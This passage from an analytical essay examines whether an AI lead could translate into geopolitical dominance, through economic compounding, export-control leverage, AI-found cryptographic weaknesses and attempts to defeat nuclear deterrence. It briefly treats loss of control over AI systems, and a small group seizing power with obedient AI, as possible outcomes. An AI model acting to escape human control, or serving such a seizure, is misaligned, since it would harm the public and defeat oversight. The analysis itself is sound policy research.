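Cyberattacks need the least physical production, and an intelligence agency could carry them out without retraining any infantry. Fog-of-war machines might need little more production than that, if they work mainly by feeding false data into a rival's systems. Drone swarms and missile defenses need factories, test ranges and people or machines to operate them. The argument that a lead in AI models makes armies unimportant is therefore much stronger for cyber operations than for the other capabilities, unless robots improve enough to build the factories.

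### Dominance, war or loss of control

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) works out what governments would do if AI could automate the main bottlenecks of AI research and if no international agreement stopped them. One factor would then drive every important capability, namely how good a country's best AI is at AI research. Superpowers would race, and the race would end in one of three ways:

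- One superpower achieves permanent global dominance.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI program while it still can, and starts a war between major powers.
- The developers lose control of their systems, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future.

Smaller countries could do little about this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make essential parts of the AI supply chain and could withhold them, but under the model's assumptions, superpowers would replace those suppliers within a few years. Most other small countries could only ally with one superpower and hope that it won, kept control of its AI, avoided a war and then respected their sovereignty.

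The three outcomes follow from the assumptions, so they are not independent evidence that the assumptions are true. If factories or adoption still limited what a superpower could do with better AI, AI capability would no longer determine everything, and the leader's advantage could be much smaller. The model also includes a case in which AI progress levels off first, but without a detailed forecast. Existing armed forces matter even in the main scenario, because a superpower that is losing the race would attack with the forces it already has.

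### How large can a lead get?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any developer could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, so a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. People who want to race seem to assume instead that some level of capability gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it, including a rival just one level down.

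Small steps limit the size of a lead only if each step takes a fair amount of time, and in an intelligence explosion they might not. If a developer passed through 15 levels in six months, a rival six months behind would be at level 15 when the leader was at level 30.

Followers can also catch up cheaply. Extra compute and data may bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier would cost more than reaching a point someone else has already reached. A follower can use distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Spies can steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, while stopping the most determined attacks by a capable state requires level five. As a last resort, a rival government can sabotage the leader's data centers or bomb them.

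The leader can answer some of these objections. Distillation works only on models whose outputs the follower can get, and a developer can keep its best models for its own research, though it would lose the revenue from selling them. AI might find improvements in algorithms that don't face the same diminishing returns, and it might help to secure the laboratories. Theft is harder to dismiss. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could steal the models under current security, and adds that it might then run its own intelligence explosion faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions. But theft of the models would not remove the leader's advantage in compute, so a thief with few chips would fall behind again as the leader's research continued, while one with plenty of chips would catch up completely.

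Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the point about an intelligence explosion, arguing that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that very fast, careless development makes it more likely that nobody does. This is a good reason for a government not to want the race, but it doesn't support the view that military adoption decides who gains the advantage, because an army that adopted AI well would be no safer from a system that nobody controls.

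Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case in payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The usual argument for racing gives a country 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the rival does, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the score when both race to 1, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a decisive lead is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their own numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back. It scores the same if the rival holds back and better, 1 instead of 0, if the rival races. Their argument therefore depends on the further claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

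Aschenbrenner also worries about control, and suggests that the leader might have to pause for about six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer. A country with a six-month lead would lose all of it during such a pause, so he wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead.

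## The view that AI leadership becomes power without passing through armies

A country with the best AI might outgrow its rivals economically, sell them models they can't do without, or read their secret messages, even if its army kept buying equipment at the usual slow pace. So far the argument about growth rests on economic models, but there are real cases from 2026 of both dependence and code-breaking.

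### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes the case for economic growth as a route to power. He asks whether a country could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage through its economy alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson expects constant growth to end once AI can do physical as well as mental work. A rich country cannot manufacture more workers today, but it could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

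In the simplest version of Davidson's argument, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country's economy is twice as large as another's and grows 4% a year while the smaller one grows 2%. After about twelve and a half years, the larger economy has doubled, and both its size and its growth rate are three times those of the smaller one. Davidson mentions that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

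Trade makes the argument harder. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so what counts is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. The United States and its allies already have that much together. For the United States alone, Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole world, so the factor presumably applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's.)

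Even without accelerating growth, a country that starts with a quarter of world output would pass half in less than five years and reach nine tenths in about 14, if it grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. To have nine tenths of world output, the country must produce nine times as much as everyone else, which is 27 times the starting ratio, and 1.26¹⁴ is roughly 26.

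This result depends on the rest of the world growing at only 3% a year for 14 years while the leader's economy doubles about every two and a half years. If the others copied the technology after five years and then also grew 30% a year, the leader's share of world output would stop rising at 52%. It would stop at 35% if they copied it after two years, and at 28% if they copied it after eight months. In Davidson's version, where larger economies grow faster, a five-year lead would be just long enough for the leader to pass half of world output, and it could then keep pulling away by refusing to trade.

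Davidson thinks the best objection to his own argument is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the performance graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Other countries can also buy robots or chips and take them apart.

He also thinks that American companies would spread the technology themselves. AI that can think but do little physical work is most valuable where there are factories and workers, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which would stay in Germany and build the next generation there. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to China.

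A government that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to accept that loss and replace foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers depend on. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy soon doubled every year or faster, it would recover quickly. The leader could also threaten to end trade to get better terms.

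Allies might also hesitate because they could be left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. But Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He thinks the most likely case is that a bloc of the United States and its allies extends today's chip export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run the government and economy. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output, and calls his conclusions "lightly held".

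Even a large lead might be temporary, since the leader would eventually run out of technology to discover and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. He also calculates how long a single company with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots would take to pass the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. It would take nine months if the factories and robots doubled every month, but almost nine years if they doubled once a year, as he estimated they would just after AGI. Davidson later added that faster doubling is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

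### When an economic lead compounds

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, expresses the disagreement about whether technology spreads fast enough as a set of equations. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that compounds until followers can no longer catch up. The leader need not be able to dominate the world by force.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI can do all the work people do. It tracks three gaps between the blocs on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means equality and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

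| Gap | What it measures | Yearly change after the initial head start ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | Quality of technology | r₁x + βd |
| z | How widely AI does the economy's work | r₂z + ρx, minus a penalty if z is larger than h |
| h | Chips, data centers and power | r₃h + μy |

y is the gap in income per person, and d is the smaller of z and h, because hardware limits how much work AI can do. The rates r₁, r₂ and r₃ describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative rate means the follower catches up through copying and investment. A positive r₁ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion. The other letters link the gaps: β is how much developers learn from AI in use, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, and μ is how much of the extra income goes into hardware. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, y is x + z.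 Otherwise it also depends on how fast the leader accumulates ordinary capital.

With plentiful hardware, a lead shrinks only if r₁ + r₂ is negative and r₁r₂ is larger than βρ. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close by 20% a year, so that r₁r₂ = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though copying is just as fast. Sytsma calls the loop between use and improvement a flywheel, and it gives some support to Ding's view that a technology's spread through the economy matters more than its invention.

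Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. The leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI, learns from it and earns more again. This loop makes the lead compound if βμ is larger than r₁(r₃ + μ). If technology and hardware gaps each close by 20% a year and μ is 0.1, any β above 0.2 is enough. A μ of 0.1 corresponds to spending about 10% of GDP a year on AI hardware, which would be like a wartime mobilization.

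Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year, nearly the same gap as in the example of 30% and 3%. In the rest, the lead compounded so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

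These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew r₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive r₁, meaning the technology lead was self-reinforcing from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 came from this group. That is nearly four fifths of the group, compared with about one in twenty of the other runs. Sytsma is right that an economic lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, but in his model it rarely becomes overwhelming within 20 years unless AI also speeds up its own improvement. This route to power therefore depends on much the same uncertain step as Aschenbrenner's argument.

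He also tested whether a follower could still react once the leader was five times richer. One package of measures restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its infrastructure construction. At medium strength, the package prevented the 100-fold gap in about two thirds of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. The measures worked better when taken earlier.

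The model leaves out trade in goods, new alliances and the possibility that people lose control of the AI. It also doesn't include armed forces, and Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would turn into military or political dominance.

### Customers who can be cut off

A country that is the only supplier of something others depend on can have power over them long before it produces nine tenths of world output. The Trump administration has welcomed this possibility. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and describes technology exports as a way to establish American "global dominance".

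Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers the same prospect from the customers' side. He counts 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax or regulate. Their access to the best models depends on American companies and the American government. Both have reasons to ration it, since foreign customers could distill or misuse the models and there may not be enough compute for everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a short list of organizations, all in the United States. When the company wanted to add more, the US government intervened. By late May, a handful of American firms had been the only ones with access to the most capable model for two months.

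A two-month delay in access to new models is probably harmless for most purposes. A hospital, for example, can work well with last year's model. But Leicht argues that no fixed level of capability is enough in cyber defense or financial trading, because the level needed depends on the opponent's AI. He also expects short delays to add up as each new model helps its users with research and production.

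The June order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly the US government could cut off access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off that day because it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. On June 26 the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

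The government said it was concerned about security, and nobody has shown that it meant to coerce its allies, but the allies learned that it could. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described frontier models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence, and reported that the White House now judged partners by how they could help America win the AI race.

Using this power also makes customers look for alternatives. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported calls for European AI sovereignty from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argued that the order damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI. A supplier that wants lasting influence has to seem reliable,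 so it can't cut customers off often.

Leicht doubts that the customers have good alternatives. Most rich countries lack the capital, talent and compute to catch up, and if they force their companies to use worse domestic models, those companies will lose business to foreign competitors. He recommends bargaining instead. A country can make the dependence mutual by hosting American data centers in return for guaranteed access to the models they run, or by keeping control of something AI developers need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory.

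As long as Chinese developers publish open-weight models, a country that loses access to Claude or ChatGPT falls only some months behind. Leicht thinks these developers are beginning to stop publishing their weights, and if they do, losing access will do much more harm.

### Code-breaking without a military program

The clearest case of AI leadership giving a state power directly came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A state that can break a widely used cryptographic system can read its rivals' communications and sometimes impersonate them.

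Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full version. It does not break full AES, and neither finding affected systems in use.

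Later findings were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been in the underlying mathematics. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the flaws.

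VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress in this field. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

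The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have an interest in continuing their research, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives, since anyone with a good enough model can look for the same flaws.

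This capability appeared during tests of general-purpose models. No army had asked for it, paid for it or set up a program to develop it, and the NSA, the world's best-equipped code-breaking agency, heard about it from private companies. Horowitz's two obstacles to adoption, cost and organizational change, would hardly matter. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, but its staff already break codes, so a better method would fit into their existing work.

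Still, a method for breaking codes is useful only to someone who has the coded messages, and intelligence agencies, unlike the companies, collect these on a large scale. They can also store messages they can't read yet, so old secrets remain at risk after everyone has moved to better encryption. A frontier developer therefore holds part of an intelligence capability and needs a government, or at least a great deal of intercepted traffic, to use it fully.

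The advantage may also be short-lived. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the flaws, the government publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, and the two companies brought their own transition forward to the first half of 2027. An attacker who wanted to exploit the flaws would have kept quiet. In this case, the developers' lead mainly gave defenders time, because the companies chose to disclose what they had found.

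According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the US government can act on a new capability before any customer, military or civilian, has the model.

### Turning wealth into force

One objection is that a rich country still needs soldiers. China had a much larger economy than Britain in 1839 but lost the First Opium War. If a country raced ahead in AI without improving its armed forces, a rival might be tempted to take by force what it could no longer win by trade. Neither Davidson nor Sytsma can answer this objection, because Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside and Sytsma's model has no armies in it.

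Part of the reply is that a large enough economy can afford an inefficient military. A country with nine tenths of world output that spends 3% of its income on defense spends 2.7% of world output. All other countries together would have to spend 27% of their income to match it. Its army could waste half its budget and still have far more to spend than any likely coalition. The gap is even larger in Sytsma's extreme cases, where a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would invest as much in one year as the follower produces in ten.

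Defending wealth can also be easier than using it to conquer. The United States doesn't need AI in its infantry to deter an invasion, since its existing weapons do that. Slow military adoption of AI would hurt it only if a rival used AI to make those weapons useless, and the rival is by assumption behind in AI.

The reply is much weaker for the early years of a lead. In the example of 30% and 3% growth, the leader has only about half of world output after five years. If everyone spends the same share of income on defense, the leader and the rest of the world then have similar budgets, and how quickly each turns money into usable forces matters a great deal. Rivals would also notice the leader's growth from trade and production figures years before it became overwhelming. They could form a bloc, withhold parts and materials, or attack with the forces they already had.

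Dependence and code-breaking give a government power faster, but less of it. Cutting off another country's access to a model can damage its companies and weaken its cyber defenses, and breaking its codes can reveal its plans. Neither can hold territory or stop an invasion, and a government that loses access can retaliate by means unrelated to AI. If that government has nuclear weapons, the country leading in AI has to be careful how much pressure it applies, however rich it has become.

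## The view that no AI lead is decisive between great powers

A country far ahead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, and some scholars of war doubt that any AI lead can change that. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues this in detail in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He accepts that AI may transform economies and make armies more effective, but he doesn't expect it to let one nuclear power conquer another, or dictate to it on matters the other considers vital.

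### What nuclear weapons changed

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even after losing every battle, as long as enough of its weapons survive the enemy's first attack. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little power to coerce it. That gap is larger than the 100-fold one that counts as overwhelming in Sytsma's model. Nuclear weapons may not be the only thing protecting North Korea, though. It also has a treaty with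 China and enough ordinary missiles and artillery to devastate Seoul, and nobody invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test.

Conflict between nuclear powers remains possible. Fearon compares it to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

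To escape this situation, the country leading in AI would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight. It might also try to cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons.

Suppose the rival has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker would destroy all of them only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 99% chance of complete success, it would need about a 99.99% chance against each target. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of the attacker's cities.

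In practice the chances would not be independent, because a very good detection method might find everything, or one flaw in it might hide a whole class of targets. The strike's success would then depend on whether that method works, which the attacker can't test on the real targets. Fearon contrasts this with air traffic control, which is also complex but runs every day, so people can learn from its failures. An attacker would have to rely on simulations. AI might improve these, but it would be hard to tell whether it had. Even testing malicious software on a rival's command network could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

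The rival would also respond. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, describe many countermeasures, most of which require no advanced AI:

| Target | What AI might add for the attacker | What the defender can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data; run fleets of underwater drones | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines, patrol defended home waters or a large lake |
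| Mobile launchers | Pick out trucks in satellite images | Build decoys, hang netting over roads, drive faster, attack satellites |
| Command networks | Find flaws in software | Disconnect systems, build spares, leave crews orders in case headquarters is destroyed |
| Missiles in flight | Distinguish warheads from decoys; design better interceptors | Add decoys, use missiles that change course, deliver bombs another way |

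Defending against missiles looks even harder than destroying them on the ground. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop weapons that arrive by other routes, such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. Fearon also sees no reason why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear bombs the way smugglers bring in drugs, which governments fail to stop.

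### Smarter and faster armies

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), University of Pennsylvania political scientist Alex Weisiger extends these doubts to ordinary battlefields. Weisiger considers AI that makes better decisions than people separately from AI that makes faster ones.

Better decisions help less in war than one might expect because opponents try to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker chooses between two roads by a private coin toss, and the defender can guard only one. Even a perfectly intelligent defender will guard the wrong road half the time. An AI might have recommended Germany's 1940 attack on France, but it couldn't have made the attack safe. Weisiger also points out that current AI solves hard problems but fails at easy ones, and opponents would look for those failures.

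However, the coin toss protects the attacker only if the defender can't guard both roads or react once the attack begins. Even if the defender can't predict the coin toss, an AI that designs cheaper drones might let it guard both roads, and faster surveillance might let it react in time.

Choosing at random also helps less in a long series of moves that both sides can see. A chess player can't beat a strong program that way. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest that a side that plans further ahead could set traps its opponent can't avoid. For example, moving supplies to a new route might look sensible to an opponent who can plan only five steps ahead, but prove disastrous at the sixth. War involves both hidden choices and long plans, and nobody has measured how much each matters, so this weakens Weisiger's argument without refuting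 it.

An army with AI could fight only as fast as factories and supply lines replaced the equipment it lost. It would keep losing equipment because modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and the enemy makes any weapon that works well its main target. Opponents would also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones. Fearon adds that better targeting probably helps defenders more, because attackers have to leave cover to take ground.

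Winning battles may not bring the desired political result either. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger expects AI propaganda to do little to change this, since people who suspect a message comes from an enemy's AI may resist more.

The political limit is strongest when the winner wants to govern the loser. A state that only wants to cripple a rival's navy doesn't need to persuade anyone. The resupply limit depends on factories, so it would matter much less if robots could expand production as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects. Weisiger himself expects AI to widen the gap between armies that have adopted it and those that haven't. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons to fall back on.

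### Limits on any intelligence

Fearon complains that debates about AGI resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything, no defense will work and there is nothing left to discuss. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. He intends his argument to cover AI at every level from current models up, though some parts of it do this better than others.

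No intelligence can predict a private coin toss without detailed information about how the coin was thrown. Better analysis also can't destroy a command bunker 700 meters underground, which Lalwani says could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. According to Fearon, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Such results usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, and an attacker with enough sensors might face an easier one. Physics also doesn't guarantee that submarines can hide, because they disturb the water and the Earth's magnetic field, and it is an open question how faint a signal future instruments could detect.

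Fearon's argument about organizations depends more on AI being only somewhat better than people. He says that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of decisions by people with different interests. He supports this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. But one of those conditions is that no one person dictates the group's ranking, and in armies commanders can order others to carry out their decisions. An AI workforce could also replace many of the people who have to agree.

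The countermeasures also take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard very fast AI progress as the main exception to their view, because a rival may not be able to adapt before the leader can act. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

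A rival would have the least time to respond if AI got better at finding its missile launchers in satellite images the leader already had. It might not notice that improvement, whereas it would notice the leader filling the oceans with sensors. Even then, the leader's government would have to trust the AI's results enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

### Isolated networks after Mythos

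Fearon and Weisiger wrote in 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking. Resilience Media reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level cyber tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a speaker said it carried out a simulated network attack that would have taken a person ten hours. A 2026 Small Wars Journal article concluded that armed forces can no longer count on fixing flaws before an enemy uses them, and must learn to operate with intruders in their networks.

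These results make it more likely that AI could disable connected military systems, but they are weaker evidence about air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger claims that AI has no reliable way across such a gap. Attackers have crossed one before, when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. But Stuxnet worked gradually, and an attack on nuclear command would have to work everywhere within minutes.

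Nuclear forces also have to communicate, partly by radio. Fearon suggested protecting these messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found make it riskier to rely on older encryption alone. The printed tables are safer because no AI, however intelligent, can work out the next code if the codes are truly random, stay secret and are used only once. An enemy could still jam the radio or bribe someone for the table.

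Governments may not take these precautions. The Federation of American Scientists warned in *On the Precipice* (2026) that replacing analog equipment with digital systems exposes American nuclear command to new kinds of attack. AI hacking therefore casts more doubt on whether existing networks are safe than on whether a country could make them safe.

Cutting communications might not prevent nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

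### How a large lead might defeat deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a country can defeat its rivals in most conflicts but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it no longer has to fear those weapons either. Fearon argues mainly against the idea of a strategic monopoly.

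Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably provide a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its nuclear forces from inside the country, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, offers a version of the argument that doesn't need robots. He argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The country ahead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in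 orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders more willing to order one.

By Pimpale's own figures, production accounts for 31–51% of spending at two American rocket companies, and research, sales and administration account for the rest. If AI did all the rest for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their original level. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70–80%. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible in production too, since some parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

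He also gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. Cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would only make it as expensive as the missile, and decoys are cheaper than missiles. The cost would have to fall by a factor of a hundred to reach the $100,000 interceptor in his example. The missile's price would also have to stay the same, which requires that the rival not get similar AI while the leader is building.

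For an AI lead to defeat nuclear deterrence, then, all of these would have to be true:

- AI finds and tracks nearly every weapon, despite decoys.
- The lead lasts long enough to build the satellites, drones and interceptors, or the breakthrough needs little new equipment.
- The rival doesn't notice in time, or can't find another way to deliver its bombs.
- The rival doesn't attack the AI program or the satellites first.
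- The leader's government is willing to bet its own cities on a plan that nobody has tested.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that bet as a strike that either succeeds, with probability π, and wins something worth V, or fails and brings damage D. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, the strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (1 − π)D/π. The prize has to be worth only about a hundredth of the damage if π is 99%, but as much as the damage if π is 50%. A ruthless government therefore wouldn't need to be certain of success, but it would need to know whether π was closer to 99% or 50%, and Fearon's point about testing is that it couldn't. The paper later assumes that the winner of a race to AGI need not fear retaliation, so its conclusions about that race are not evidence against Fearon.

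A partial success could still give a country a real advantage, though one well short of world domination. American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, while most academic theorists think either loss would be enough to deter an attack. A country that expected to suffer less damage because of AI could bid higher in Fearon's auction and might win more disputes over, for example, a distant island.

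### The spread to small groups

Fearon worries more about what AI will do for terrorists than for great powers. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, he expects more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, since they fear retaliation and might infect their own populations, but a small group may not care and may have no territory to retaliate against.

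Until now, such groups have struggled to produce and spread biological weapons in large amounts, and doing so makes them easier to detect. A disease that spreads by itself would remove much of that obstacle. AI might also help develop vaccines, but people would still have to make and distribute them in time.

The ability to hack may spread in a similar way. In April 2026, a War on the Rocks article argued that Anthropic's Mythos model was likely to give nearly anyone a power to coerce others that only the strongest governments used to have. That was premature while Anthropic limited access to a few organizations, but open-weight models have usually caught up with closed ones within months.

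Fearon also expects AI to make propaganda more effective, mostly by spreading distrust, which would make it harder for governments to organize a response to any of these threats.

The United States and China both have reasons to keep such weapons away from small groups, much as Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. But compliance would be harder to check, because a laboratory working on a weapon can look much like one working on a vaccine, while a uranium enrichment plant is difficult to hide.

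## Nuclear weapons and blitzkrieg as models for AI

People who disagree about AI and power often rely on different historical precedents, and both sides simplify the history. Those who expect the first country with AGI to dominate tend to compare it to the atomic bomb. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, says that company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei talk about AGI as a Manhattan Project moment, after which war will never be the same. Those who think the outcome depends on how well countries adopt AI prefer to compare it to electricity, or to Germany's defeat of France in 1940, when the German army made much better use of similar equipment.

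### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime program that the US government paid for and controlled. Other countries also studied nuclear fission during the war, but according to the Department of Energy's official history (2010), only the Americans turned the discovery into a usable weapon. They tested a bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks later. One specially trained bomber unit dropped both bombs, so the rest of the armed forces did not have to change.

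For the next four years no other country had the bomb. If possession of a revolutionary weapon brings domination, it should have done so then. But the United States had very few bombs, as figures that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified show:

| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US atomic bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 | 438 |

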